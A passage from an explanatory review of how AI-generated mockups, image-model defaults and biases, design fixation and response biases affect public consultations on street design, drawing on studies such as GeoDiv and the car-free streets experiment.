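Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and put the average effect at 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), including Goldstein of the organ-donation study, also rejected the optimistic reading in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a later synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, with about 30 million participants, whose small positive average also became indistinguishable from zero after correction.

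These averages cover reminders, labels and other nudges as well as defaults. Defaults belong to the group of nudges that change the structure of a choice, which did best in the reanalysis by Maier and colleagues. That group's average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a credible interval from 0.00 to 0.43, and the evidence for any average effect was inconclusive. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.23 and the evidence leaned towards an effect.

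Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected to averaging such different interventions. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) develops this objection. The corrected models estimate an average effect near zero, but they also imply that true effects vary widely. Among effects in the intended direction, the estimated average is 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the method. Those two figures offer limited reassurance, because the average of only positive effects is always positive. The wide variation is a better argument against relying on the overall average. Maier and colleagues also accept that some nudges may work even if the average effect is zero.

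The figure of 0.68 for defaults is therefore probably too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues did look for publication bias and found, if anything, that large effects were missing, but they warn that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much. The evidence still shows that some defaults have large effects, and that a default's effect depends heavily on its design. Multiplying the number of residents at a meeting by 27 per cent would not give a reliable estimate of how many the picture swayed.

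### Which parts of a consultation are defaults

The design shown in a single official rendering is the default if the city will build it unless residents object by the deadline. It then influences residents through all three channels: objecting takes effort, the city appears to recommend the design, and people measure changes against it. If the city will drop the scheme unless residents actively support it, the existing street is the default and the rendering is only a proposal.

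The first of four generated variants becomes a default when the software opens it for editing unless someone clicks on another, or when the facilitator leaves it on the screen and the group carries on from there. Usually it is not a default. In Montréal, for example, the first picture gained nothing from being first if nobody gave it a heart. The first picture may still get more attention, but that is an order effect.

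This second route is easy to miss. In *Fixation by Design*, an essay drawing on architecture courses, Humbi Song argues that designers often go along with the tool's first output without noticing that they have decided to. A student arrives with an unresolved but promising spatial idea and generates an image. Forty minutes later the student is refining that image and has often forgotten the best parts of the idea. The tool has shown only one direction, and with a deadline coming it is hard to turn back.

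Song calls the first output an "anchor", but "default" fits better, because the output contains no amount for the student to consider and stays because nobody replaces it. The account of the student comes from one teacher's observation, but Song also cites a controlled experiment, presented in 2024, in which people using AI image tools showed more design fixation and had less varied and less original ideas than people working without AI. Residents may be more susceptible than design students because they have less practice noticing what the generator has filled in. Song also points out that much of what designers know about proportion, scale and materials is hard to put into words. The model has to supply whatever a person can't describe in the prompt.

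Inpainting changes only the area a user brushes over, so everything else stays as it was by default. Whether this is harmless depends on the starting picture. In a photograph, the unbrushed area shows the real street, but in a generated picture it contains details the model generated earlier, which remain until an edit covers them. Regenerating the whole scene removes many of these details but adds new ones, which stay unless somebody objects.

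An unrequested detail that nobody comments on is a default if the picture goes forward to the next round, the project brief or a dataset of preferences, but it disappears if the organiser keeps only people's comments and discards the picture. A detail can persist without a psychological default effect. Residents who never noticed the armrests did not read them as a recommendation or fear losing them. The armrests stayed because no one acted to remove them.

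### What silence tells a planner

Suppose half the residents at a meeting like the armrests and half dislike them. Of those who like them, 95 per cent say nothing. Of those who dislike them, 80 per cent also say nothing, because it is a small matter and there are larger ones to discuss. The share of silent residents who like the armrests is then

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54.

Before the meeting, the planner put the chance that a resident liked the armrests at 50 per cent, and a resident's silence raises that only to 54 per cent. If the facilitator points at the armrests and asks for objections, so that only 20 per cent of those who dislike them keep quiet, silence raises the chance to 0.95 ÷ 1.15, or 83 per cent. These numbers are invented, but in general silence is evidence of approval only to the extent that people who disapproved would have spoken.

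A picture of a street scene includes a paving pattern, a kerb height, lamp posts, plants of a dozen species and ages, and several people with particular faces and clothes. A group that spends three hours on such scenes will mention only a handful of these details, however strongly its members might feel about the rest if asked. Many residents also have no opinion on the kerb, so counting them as supporters records a preference they don't have.

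No one can ask about every detail, so it helps to know which details an image generator is likely to fill in, and which people those details are likely to be wrong for.

### What the models fill in

Researchers also use "default" for whatever a model tends to draw when the prompt doesn't specify a detail. Such a feature is only a statistical tendency of the model until someone keeps the picture.

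These defaults are strong for buildings and roads. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) generated 160,000 pictures with three versions of Stable Diffusion and with FLUX.1, another open model. The prompts named only an object and a country, such as a house in Egypt. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, classified the pictures and matched human judgements 86 per cent of the time on a test sample. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, 99 per cent of Egyptian houses were stone and 88 per cent of British ones were brick. Across the models, 77 per cent of cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85 per cent of those in the United States had a paved road. Most backgrounds were quiet and empty, whatever the country.

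If 88 per cent of generated pictures of a British house show brick, four independent pictures will all show brick about 60 per cent of the time (0.88⁴), so a group shown four pictures will often see no alternative to brick.

Newer models did not offer more variety. Basu and colleagues scored the variety of each object's appearance from 0, when every picture is the same, to 1, when all the options are equally common. The oldest model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, scored 0.51 and the newer 3.5 scored 0.40, while a set of real photographs collected around the world scored 0.60. FLUX.1 also made nearly everything look well kept, averaging 4.73 out of 5 for physical condition. Few people at a meeting will object to a clean bench and fresh paint, but upkeep costs money every year, and a picture that leaves out that cost makes whatever the city has proposed look better than it is.

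The people in generated images are just as uniform. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, used two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, to generate 3,200 photorealistic pictures of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" or "someone". Face-analysis software classed over 96 per cent of the subjects as white. Gemini's were 94 per cent women and GPT's 71 per cent men, and children and old people seldom appeared with either. The results also depended on wording that no resident would think of as a choice. In GPT Image, "a human being" was a man 99 per cent of the time and "someone" was a woman 73 per cent of the time. These were pictures of single people, and crowds in a plaza may be more mixed, but planners should check whether the people in an image match local residents in age and ethnicity before showing it to them.

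Naming a place in the prompt helps only if the model associates the right things with it. In *AI's Blind Spots*, Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2025) prompted FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 for street views of every American state and state capital and of "USA", without mentioning weather, season or people. Both models distinguished desert states from mountain ones when the prompt named them. "USA" produced a big-city street, similar to the pictures of New Jersey or Illinois and unlike those of Hawaii or Arizona. The images of some small capitals were entirely wrong, such as those of Olympia, Washington, which showed ancient Greek architecture.

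Names that a model doesn't know may cause worse problems. Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that Midjourney, a commercial image generator, returned closely similar pictures for many unrelated prompts. This can happen when a prompt contains terms the model doesn't know, and the name of a local square could well be one of them.

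The training pictures are part of the reason. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) report that in three large datasets with English captions, the United States, Britain and Canada supplied 48 per cent of the pictures whose location could be worked out. Africa supplied 3.8 per cent and South America 1.8 per cent. Among pictures with Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4 per cent. Residents may not be able to solve this by prompting in their own language. In *Where Culture Fades*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) found that prompts in languages other than English often still produced culturally neutral or English-biased images, even though the models had the relevant cultural knowledge.

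Some unrequested details come from a language model, which many commercial systems use to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. Users usually can't switch this off. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) tested the rewriting in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 with 280 everyday subjects, including housing, transport and public spaces, in 31 combinations of language and place.

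Compared with naming no country, naming the United States changed the rewritten prompt the least. Naming Finland added snow, pine and birch, even to prompts about advertising or politics. Naming Saudi Arabia added deserts and palms, naming Mexico added cactuses, and naming Switzerland added chalets and fondue. A resident who names a country only to say where the street is can therefore change the weather and greenery in the mockup.

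Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting was responsible by giving the original and rewritten prompts to two image models that don't rewrite prompts themselves. Kangaroos were distinctive of the Australian images, and cobblestones and pubs of the British ones, only when the prompts had been rewritten. India was a partial exception, because the image models added some cultural markers even with the original prompts. The test covered four English-speaking settings, and a smaller test covered Switzerland, so the cause is less certain elsewhere.

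Helsinki residents will notice if an image shows snow on a playground in July and ask for its removal. Such stereotypes may do less damage in a consultation than a plausible kerb or an ordinary bench, which nobody has a reason to question. The rewritten prompt can help residents spot these less obvious additions because it describes some of them. Ordinary web interfaces hide this prompt, but a facilitator who uses the model's programming interface can often read it, print it and let residents cross things out. The prompt would not reveal every addition, however. Depending on the system, only 33 to 46 per cent of the distinctive features that Urman and colleagues found in the pictures were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts.

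## Design probes, prototypes and fixation on a first example

Unrequested details in an image matter much more when a planner is trying to measure what residents want than when the planner only wants to get them talking. Designers sometimes start such conversations with a design probe, an open-ended object or task that prompts people to share something about their lives rather than testing a proposal.

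Gaver, Dunne and Pacenti (1999) introduced design probes in *Cultural Probes*. They were designing technology for older people in a district of Oslo, in the Bijlmer, a large planned community near Amsterdam, and in the Tuscan village of Peccioli. At local meetings they handed out plastic envelopes containing postcards with questions such as what place art had in the person's life, a disposable camera with requests for pictures such as "something boring", and maps on which to mark where they liked to daydream. One map, labelled "if Peccioli were New York", came with stickers that ranged from the Statue of Liberty to people injecting drugs. People posted the items back over the next month or so, some of them blank.

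Gaver and colleagues wanted these replies as "inspirational data" to stimulate their own imaginations. They did not want to measure support for anything, and the replies could not have been used to do so. They worried that a more direct approach would tie the designs to needs people already understood, and that official-looking questionnaires would make them seem like doctors diagnosing a problem. They also meant the probes to affect the older people who received them, and thought that what those people learned mattered as much as what the researchers learned. They never formally analysed the replies. Instead, they drew up proposals, such as a network of computer displays on which older residents of the Bijlmer could share their values with the neighbourhood, and took these back to the groups for discussion.

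A prototype is an early version of a particular proposal that people try so the designer can find out whether it works. A survey stimulus is something respondents see under controlled conditions so a researcher can compare their answers. The same generated picture of a plaza could be a prototype, a survey stimulus or a probe, depending on how the planner uses it. If the planner asks a wheelchair user whether she could get past the bench, the picture is a prototype. If half the residents rate a version with a wooden bench and the other half rate one with a steel bench, it is a survey stimulus. If the planner gives residents the picture and asks who would never sit there, it is a probe.

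### When researchers count the replies

*How HCI Interprets the Probes* (Boehner, Vertesi and colleagues, 2007) looked at about 90 papers on human-computer interaction that mentioned probes. Most of the papers used probes to collect data. Researchers replaced the probes' odd questions with direct ones, checked whether two coders read the replies the same way, ran statistics, and listed what users in general needed.

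Boehner and colleagues object to counting a few personal, fragmentary replies and treating the results as representative. They do not object to adapting the probe method, and they disagree among themselves about its merits. They quote a later explanation by Gaver's team that the probes were ambiguous to stop the designers from "believing that we can look into their heads". Direct questions are easier to interpret, but they make surprises less likely, and the probes were meant to produce surprises.

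The same objection applies to generated mockups. It's fine for a picture used as a probe to influence people, because nobody will treat the result as a measurement. If the picture gets a resident thinking about benches for the first time, it has worked. But the planner can't then count the responses as votes. If twelve residents mention wooden benches after seeing a picture of one, the planner has learned only that benches are worth discussing. The Montréal workshop mixed these purposes, since the pictures were meant to provoke ideas and people also marked the ones they liked with hearts. A planner can do both, but should count preferences later, using material made for that purpose.

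### One prototype or several

Designers want people to criticise a prototype, but people are often reluctant to. *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right* (Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues, 2006) tested whether people criticise more freely when they see several designs. The 48 participants used paper prototypes of a touch screen that controlled a house's heating and cooling. The three versions had identical functions but were built around dials, drop-down lists or sliders on a timeline. Twelve people tried all three versions, and the other 36 tried one each, with twelve people per version. The table gives their average ratings out of ten.

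| Prototype | Seen alone | Seen with the other two | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dials | 9.08 | 8.13 | 0.004 |
| Lists | 8.83 | 8.39 | 0.064 |
| Sliders | 7.92 | 6.89 | 0.014 |

People rated every version lower when they had seen the others. The drop was about a point for the dials and the sliders, which is more than one standard deviation, but the smaller drop for the lists could be due to chance. People who saw all three were also more willing to criticise. The researchers had expected that seeing alternatives would also make people a good source of ideas for improvement, but it did not.

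Tohidi and colleagues had predicted lower ratings when people saw several designs, partly because showing several makes it obvious that nobody has committed to one, so criticism feels less rude. That is plausible, but someone who has just used a better thermostat may also notice more faults in a worse one. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show whether the higher ratings for a single design were inflated by politeness or were honest opinions formed without a comparison. Either way, a planner who shows a single mockup and reports an average of nine out of ten should expect that the average would have been lower if people had also seen alternatives.

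The thermostat's designers deliberately took three different approaches, but the four pictures an image generator makes from one prompt may be too similar to count as alternatives in this sense.

### Pleasing the person who asks

Tohidi and colleagues quote earlier researchers who found people unwilling to criticise a design even when encouraged to, and who suspected that some did not want to hurt the feelings of whoever was running the test. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this kind of bias through 450 interviews in Bangalore, India, in *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*. People were about 2.5 times more likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it, even when the alternative was identical. If that means 2.5 people chose the interviewer's version for every one who chose the other, it got about 71 per cent of the choices, compared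 with the 50 per cent expected without bias.

The figure rose to five times when the interviewer was a foreign researcher who needed a translator, according to an announcement of a talk by Dell. People preferred the interviewer's version even when the researchers had made it obviously worse. Courtesy or deference seems to be the only plausible explanation.

A resident looking at a mockup is often talking to someone who works for the organisation that made it. The bias may be smaller in a city where people are used to complaining to the council, and it probably differs between residents. Those who feel the greatest social distance from the planner may be the most polite, and their politeness would look like support. Gaver and colleagues' best evidence that they understood the older people was that the groups recognised themselves in the proposals. The result weakens that evidence too, because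 the groups were responding to visiting designers who had introduced the envelopes as "a kind of gift".

A label can also change preferences. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) labelled devices such as computer mice and keyboards "new". People performed slightly better with these devices, for example missing 9.7 per cent less often with the "new" mouse, but the label changed their preferences more than their performance. It also affected the judgements of people who were comfortable with technology. The same bias could affect a consultation that compares a mockup with a photograph of the existing street, because everyone knows which one is new.

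### Fixation on an example

A picture can change the ideas people come up with themselves, apart from any effect politeness has on what they say about it. Design fixation is the tendency to reuse features of an earlier example, including its flaws, when devising something new. Unlike anchoring, it does not require a number.

Jansson and Smith published the classic experiments on design fixation in 1991. According to *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), all participants received the same design problem, but only some also received an example solution. The two groups produced similar numbers of designs. Those who had seen the example produced designs that were more like it and, in a later experiment, less original. People may copy a feature of an example even when it does not suit the task.

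Fixation can be unconscious, but Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite a classification by Youmans and Arciszewski that also includes people who see alternatives and set them aside, and firms that deliberately keep to what they know. The difference matters to a planner because a resident who never noticed that the picture gave her the idea of a wooden bench may not have expressed a preference. A resident who thought about steel and still kept the wooden bench has expressed one, even if a design researcher would call it fixation.

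### The Midjourney experiment

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues tested whether an image generator helps people move away from a first example. This is very probably the 2024 experiment that Humbi Song cites. They recruited 60 students with some visual design experience and gave each 20 minutes to sketch as many different avatars as possible for a kind, intelligent chatbot. The brief included an example, a cute robot with 14 features that the researchers could look for later. Twenty students worked without aid, twenty could search Google Images and twenty could use Midjourney V4, the default version in May 2023.

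The researchers used four measures:

- The fixation score is the number of the example's features that a sketch repeats, divided by 14.
- Fluency is the number of sketches a person made.
- Variety depends on how many kinds of idea a person had. Two raters sorted all 277 sketches into 83 clusters, and the score is (clusters containing the person's sketches − 1) ÷ (83 − 1).
- Originality is 1 − (other participants with a sketch in the same cluster ÷ all other participants), so an idea that nobody else had scores 1.

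In a typical sketch, people without an aid repeated about 3.3 of the 14 features, people with image search about 4.6, and people with Midjourney about 4.9. These numbers are converted from the study's statistical model, where the effect was 0.32 standard deviations for Midjourney (89 per cent interval 0.11 to 0.54) and 0.27 for image search (0.05 to 0.48).

The next table gives the probability, under the same kind of model, that each aid made people do worse than they would have with no aid. The image-search figures for variety and originality are calculated from the Bayes factors the study reports.

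| Outcome | Image search | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| More features copied | 98% | over 99% |
| Fewer sketches | 98% | 76% |
| Less variety | 92% | 86% |
| Less originality | 80% | 97% |

The evidence on copying is strong for an experiment of this size, but the other results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Midjourney lowered originality by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers call negligible. Its effect on the number of sketches disappeared when the analysis controlled for time spent sketching, so people probably drew less because they were busy with prompts.

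Midjourney increased copying by only 0.05 more than Google image search did, far less than the uncertainty in either estimate, and image search reduced the number and variety of sketches more. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people copy more when they look at pictures while designing, but poor evidence that generated pictures are worse than found ones. Planners who went back to showing photographs of other cities' parks might not avoid the problem.

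Much of the copying seems to have started with the prompts. Participants wrote 117 prompts, averaging 3.5 words. Of these, 44 per cent reused a word from the brief and 57 per cent mentioned a robot or chatbot. Midjourney returned images of robots, and 44 per cent of its 468 pictures resembled the example. One participant described the next step as "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it a little bit".

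Sketches tended to contain more features of the example when the latest pictures before them did (a rank correlation of 0.56, across 82 sketches). This is consistent with people copying from the pictures but doesn't prove it, because someone who already had robots in mind would ask for robots and draw robots regardless of what the pictures showed.

Some participants moved away from the example robot but then stayed close to the images Midjourney generated. One typed "goddess" and drew three similar women's faces, all close to the generated pictures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. The fixation score does not capture it, because a woman's face shares few features with the robot. This may be the most relevant result for consultations, where there is often no official example and the generated picture is the first thing to copy. The Montréal residents who began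 typing "wooden bench" could be an example of it.

### Studies that disagree

Fu, Bin and colleagues (2024), in *Creativity in the Age of AI*, got a more favourable result. They asked 36 designers to make social media advertisements for a real organisation, once with ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2 and once without. Five experts from the organisation, who did not know which designs were made with AI, rated those designs as more creative and weirder. Their ratings of usefulness and visual appeal did not differ significantly between the two sets. Designers new to such tools also did better afterwards on a test of thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects.

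This contradicts the Midjourney experiment less than it seems to. Fu and colleagues' experts judged whole advertisements, and DALL-E could supply the pictures, so a high creativity score may be partly due to DALL-E. The main comparison also did not measure how closely people had followed the generated pictures, and an expert can find a design creative even if it is mostly a copy of one.

In *The effects of generative AI model type and visual stimuli type*, Ge and Hou (2025) studied 84 environmental design students who had all spent a day learning the tools. The students used either a text-to-image tool (ChatGPT-4o) or one that starts from an existing image (Midjourney), and worked with either abstract or realistic visual material. Judges compared each student's sketches with the generated pictures the student had used, which should detect fixation displacement. Text prompts and abstract material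 led to more creative designs, although Ge and Hou still warn of fixation. Every group used AI, so the study can't show whether the students would have done better without it. The results suggest that how people use the generator matters, and that starting from a finished image may be worse for new ideas than starting from words.

The range of images a generator produces also limits the choice. In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) had ten novice designers use ChatGPT and Midjourney to design office chairs. They argue that the models themselves show design fixation, meaning that their output keeps to a narrow range, partly because of how people prompt. "Fixation" is a stretched term for this and the sample is small, but the practical point is sound. If a person's prompt stays close to an example and the model mostly produces common designs,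 asking for more pictures may not widen the choice much.

A bigger obstacle to applying any of these studies to a consultation is that their participants were designing something. The Midjourney group was told to produce as many different ideas as possible, so copying counted as failure. A resident who is asked what she wants doesn't need to be original, and if she copies the picture, she may simply like it. A planner therefore can't use fixation scores to measure how much a picture distorted anyone's preferences.

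The fixation studies are still relevant to prompted images because a resident who writes a prompt is doing some design work. The evidence therefore bears more directly on the wording of the Montréal prompts than on the hearts beside the pictures. The students copied even though the researchers had asked them for different ideas. Residents usually aren't asked for different ideas, so they may well copy more.

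### Rough pictures and wrong ones

If polished examples encourage copying, rougher ones might reduce it. Tohidi and colleagues cite several studies in which rough and polished prototypes gave comparable usability data, which show where people get stuck. These findings are less relevant to preferences. A paper drawing can reveal a confusing button as well as a screen can, but whether someone likes a plaza may depend on the evening light in the picture. Evidence about ideas is more relevant here. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Cheng and others in which rough, abstract or half-finished examples led to more varied ideas and less fixation.

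Guridi, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *From Fake Perfects to Conversational Imperfects*, argue that mistakes in generated pictures can be useful. They held nine interviews, each about an hour long, with second-generation immigrants from Latin America aged 18 to 35 about improving River Garden Park in Los Angeles. One researcher asked questions while an assistant typed prompts, mostly into DreamStudio, an image tool from Stability AI. Participants described a memory of a park, then an ideal public space, and finally the changes they would make to a photograph of River Garden Park.

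"Fake perfects" are pictures that looked good or matched the description but led to little conversation. One woman said that a picture of a playground she remembered was "exactly like this one", except that the sand should be yellower, and she had almost nothing to add. "Conversational imperfects" are flawed pictures that got people talking. When the software muddled the sports fields in a park that another woman remembered, she explained where the playground, the soccer field and the basketball court had been, and where she and her aunt would have stood.

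This is a good use of an inaccurate picture, and it was unlikely to influence her, because she had been to the park and knew what was wrong. She could not check a picture of an imagined park in this way. She later chose a picture with patches of colour in the sky as her favourite. The facilitator asked why, and the colours she liked went into the design for River Garden Park. Guridi and colleagues say that she identified the palette only when she saw it. She may have discovered a taste she already had, or picked one up from the picture. The prompt for that picture had included yellow, red and purple flowers, which is some evidence that she liked bright colours beforehand.

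In one of the study's best examples, a participant could not think of anything to represent her Mexican heritage until she saw a mural in a picture. She then remembered her mother talking about murals back home, and a mural of the Virgin Mary where she herself lived. The picture was hardly flawed, because the prompt had asked for "Mexican cultural paintings" and the mural was roughly what the assistant had requested. The case supports using pictures to jog people's memories, and this picture did so without needing to be wrong.

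The general claim that flaws help is harder to support. Guridi and colleagues define conversational imperfects as flawed pictures that led to rich conversation, so every picture with that label did so by definition. Testing the claim would require comparing conversations about flawed and accurate pictures, including flawed pictures that did not lead to rich conversation. The team does compare its interviews with eight it held without pictures in 2023, and finds more detail about space in the interviews with pictures. But the earlier eight involved different people and a different park, and the researchers who ran the interviews also judged how rich they were.

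Much of the benefit may come from a skilled facilitator. The patches of colour were useful only because somebody asked about them, and a better follow-up question might have improved the conversation about the playground. Politeness could also explain some of the short answers, since calling a picture exactly right is an easy way to be kind to the assistant who has just made it.

Team members wondered whether the first pictures had shaped the rest of a session, and one said that after the first results it was hard to get past limited expressions of heritage such as colours and flags. Another admitted, "We don't know if the AI is driving too much". A picture can prompt a long, detailed conversation by reminding someone of her life or by giving her many new things to talk about, and it is not possible to tell from the length of the transcript which of these happened.

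Newer models make fewer of the obvious mistakes that people can correct. Guridi and colleagues suggest giving organisers a simple control over how random the pictures are, but more randomness would also add details that nobody asked for. Asking for a rough sketch seems safer, since it leaves more of the scene undecided.

Guridi and colleagues recommend using AI as a design probe, and their interviews make the most sense when read that way. The facilitator's notes about the mother's murals are better evidence of what she cares about than the picture with the mural in it, so a planner could keep the notes and discard the picture.

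## Experiments on images and stated preferences

A planner who wants to count preferences needs to know how much the pictures affected those preferences. Researchers can measure this by randomly assigning people to receive a description of a proposal in either words or pictures, then asking everyone the same question. Economists and psychologists have run a fair number of these experiments, mostly with photographs, drawings or computer renderings. The closest test of generated images is the experiment on car-free American streets that Nayak and colleagues cite.

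### Car-free streets

Dubey, Hardy and colleagues recruited 1,529 Americans online in December 2022 for *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies* (2024). Participants read about an invented transport bill that promised more public transport, better pavements, and bus and bike lanes on major roads. According to MIT Sloan, where Dubey worked, the bill would cost $500 billion and halve car dependency. The researchers deliberately worded it to be ambitious and antagonistic.

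After each of the three proposals, participants saw a photograph of a well-known street as it is now, such as Interstate 35 in Austin, Texas. A second screen then presented the same street after the bill, using a short description for one group, a simple cartoon for another, and a photorealistic picture for the rest. The researchers made the photorealistic pictures with DALL-E 2, using inpainting to alter the street, and did not tell participants that AI was involved. Everyone then rated their support for the bill from 1 to 10 and said whether they would sign a petition for it. The study took about two minutes.

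The analysis left out people who failed an attention check or spent less than four seconds on the bill, which left 1,486.

| What people saw | People | Average support | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 506 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Cartoons | 491 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Generated pictures | 489 | 6.4 | 3.1 |

The generated pictures raised support by 1.0 point compared with text and by 0.4 compared with cartoons, or about 0.32 and 0.13 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the picture group gives a higher rating than a random person from the text group about 59 per cent of the time, which is a real but modest effect. Answers given after high and low anchors typically differ by about 0.8 standard deviations, though those experiments compare two anchors with each other rather than one anchor with no anchor.

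The cartoons alone produced 0.6 of the 1.0-point gain. Dubey and colleagues had included them to test whether their AI-generated images did more than attract attention. The images did have a larger effect than the cartoons, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.036). Chance may have slightly inflated the cartoons' effect, because Republicans, who liked the bill least, made up 20 per cent of the text group but only 15 per cent of the cartoon group. With the same share of Republicans in every group, the cartoons would account for about half of the gain, although this estimate is approximate because the published averages are rounded. Either way, much of the effect did not depend on photorealism or AI.

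Republicans responded differently. Their average support was 3.7 with text, 3.5 with cartoons and 4.8 with realistic generated pictures. The share willing to sign the petition was about the same with text (17.6 per cent, 18 of 102 people) and cartoons (16.7 per cent, 12 of 72), but nearly twice as high with generated pictures (32.5 per cent, 27 of 83).

Dubey and colleagues conclude that their approach was particularly effective with Republicans. But compared with text, the gain was 1.1 points among Republicans, barely more than the roughly 0.9 points that the published averages imply for everyone else. The pictures stand out among Republicans only when compared with the cartoons, which just 72 Republicans saw.

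After publishing its analysis plan, the team repeated the experiment in August 2023 with 1,600 new people and new pictures, this time from Stable Diffusion. The generated pictures raised support again. The pattern among Republicans was similar, but not all the differences were statistically significant.

In this second study, people also rated from 1 to 10 how well the visuals helped them imagine the results of the bill and how much they thought the bill would improve their lives.

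| What people saw | Helped them imagine | Would improve their lives |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Cartoons | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Generated pictures | 8.4 | 6.0 |

Dubey and colleagues take this as a sign that the pictures worked by helping people imagine a better life. They may well be partly right, but people who liked the bill may also have rated the visuals more generously, and the ratings can't show which came first. The explanation also fits poorly with the cartoon results, because people found cartoons less helpful to the imagination than plain text, yet cartoons had raised support in the first study.

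### What the streets experiment leaves open

All of the generated pictures were favourable to the bill. None was a photorealistic picture of, for example, a half-empty boulevard in the rain or a delivery driver stuck behind a bus lane. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeing a concrete picture from that of seeing a flattering one. If unfavourable pictures had lowered support by a point, a planner would know that the choice of picture mattered more than whether to use pictures at all.

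The prompts for the first study came from Zach Katz of Better Streets AI, a project that makes pictures of streets redesigned for people instead of cars. Rethink35, which campaigns against widening the Austin motorway, advised on the pictures for the second. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge both. They wanted to find out whether pictures could increase support, so it made sense to get help from people who are good at making appealing ones, but a city that wants to measure support would have to choose its pictures differently.

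Participants also saw the present street before the future one. The picture group went straight from a photograph of traffic to a matching picture without it, which may have made the new street look better than it would have alone. The text and cartoon groups saw the same traffic but had no equally realistic image of the future street to compare it with. The images also differed in other ways, although the researchers found that the cartoons and generated pictures were similarly colourful.

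The bill and the petition were hypothetical, so participants committed to nothing by saying yes. There was no follow-up a week later, so it is unknown how long the extra point lasted. It is also unclear whether the extra point would have remained if the pictures had been labelled as AI-generated.

In *Visualizing greener cities*, a commentary in the same journal, Metze and Rojas-Padilla (2024) welcome the result as a way to build support for green policies. They ask which kinds of image work, and whether the cause is colour, composition, realism, the people in the scene or the story it tells. They also ask why Republicans reacted differently and whether it matters who makes and spreads an image. That last question seems the most important for consultation, where the maker is often the body proposing the project. They wrongly report that the cartoons also raised Republican support, which in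 the original paper averaged 3.5 with cartoons and 3.7 with text.

Dubey and colleagues call for tests with real transport proposals and real civic action. No one appears to have run such tests or repeated their study with newer image models.

### How a choice experiment works

Economists use choice experiments to measure what residents would give up to get a nicer street, which a rating from 1 to 10 cannot show. Respondents choose repeatedly between options whose features vary systematically, and economists infer from these choices how much weight respondents give each feature.

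In *Citizen Preferences over Non-Hydrological Attributes of Green Infrastructure*, Ready and Shr (2017) surveyed people about green spaces that absorb stormwater, asking them to choose between two neighbourhoods that were alike except for their green space. They varied the number of plant species, how often water stood on the ground, how much of the area was mown, how formal the layout was, and a cost of up to $110 a year. If someone picks the neighbourhood with more species even though it costs $40 more, that choice is evidence of how much they value the extra species. One choice provides very little information, but a few thousand are enough to separate the effects of the features, because the researchers vary them independently.

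The usual model assumes that every option has a value V, which is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, plus a random part for everything the researcher can't see. People choose whichever option has the higher total. Under a standard assumption about the random part, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

e^V(A) ÷ (e^V(A) + e^V(B)).

Software then looks for the weights that make the observed choices most likely.

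Suppose, with invented numbers, that a row of trees has a weight of 0.6 and each dollar of yearly cost has a weight of −0.02. A street with trees for $20 a year has a value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the same street without trees for nothing has a value of 0. The model predicts that people choose the trees 55 per cent of the time. At $30 a year, both values are 0 and the split is even. So $30 is the willingness to pay for the trees, and there is a shortcut for finding it:

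willingness to pay = weight of the feature ÷ weight of a dollar (ignoring the minus sign).

Ready and Shr's respondents would pay about $55 a year for a medium variety of plants instead of a low one, and about $53 for a high variety. They would need about $134 a year in compensation to accept water that never drains. They hardly cared whether the layout was formal.

If pictures make people choose more erratically than text does, every weight shrinks by the same proportion, including the weight of a dollar, and the division cancels the change. In the invented example, the weights might fall to 0.3 and −0.01, but the willingness to pay would still be $30. A change in willingness to pay is therefore better evidence than a change in the raw weights that a picture altered people's priorities. But a picture can also raise willingness to pay by making people care less about money, even if they don't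 like trees any more than before.

### Text against pictures

The standard way to test the effect of pictures in a choice experiment is to split respondents at random into groups and give each group a different version of the same questionnaire.

Shr, Ready and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Visual Representations Influence Survey Responses?*, presented the features of green infrastructure to people as text, images or both. People given both put more weight on the visually prominent features than people given only one. They were also less likely to ignore a feature altogether, but images made people's choices less consistent from one question to the next.

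The extra weight on visible features is a problem for mockups because much of what people care about in a green space isn't visible. Ready and Shr's respondents strongly agreed that green spaces should improve water quality (averaging about 4.1 out of 5), and worried even more that pools would breed mosquitoes (4.3). A picture shows how many kinds of flower there are, but not clean rivers or mosquitoes.

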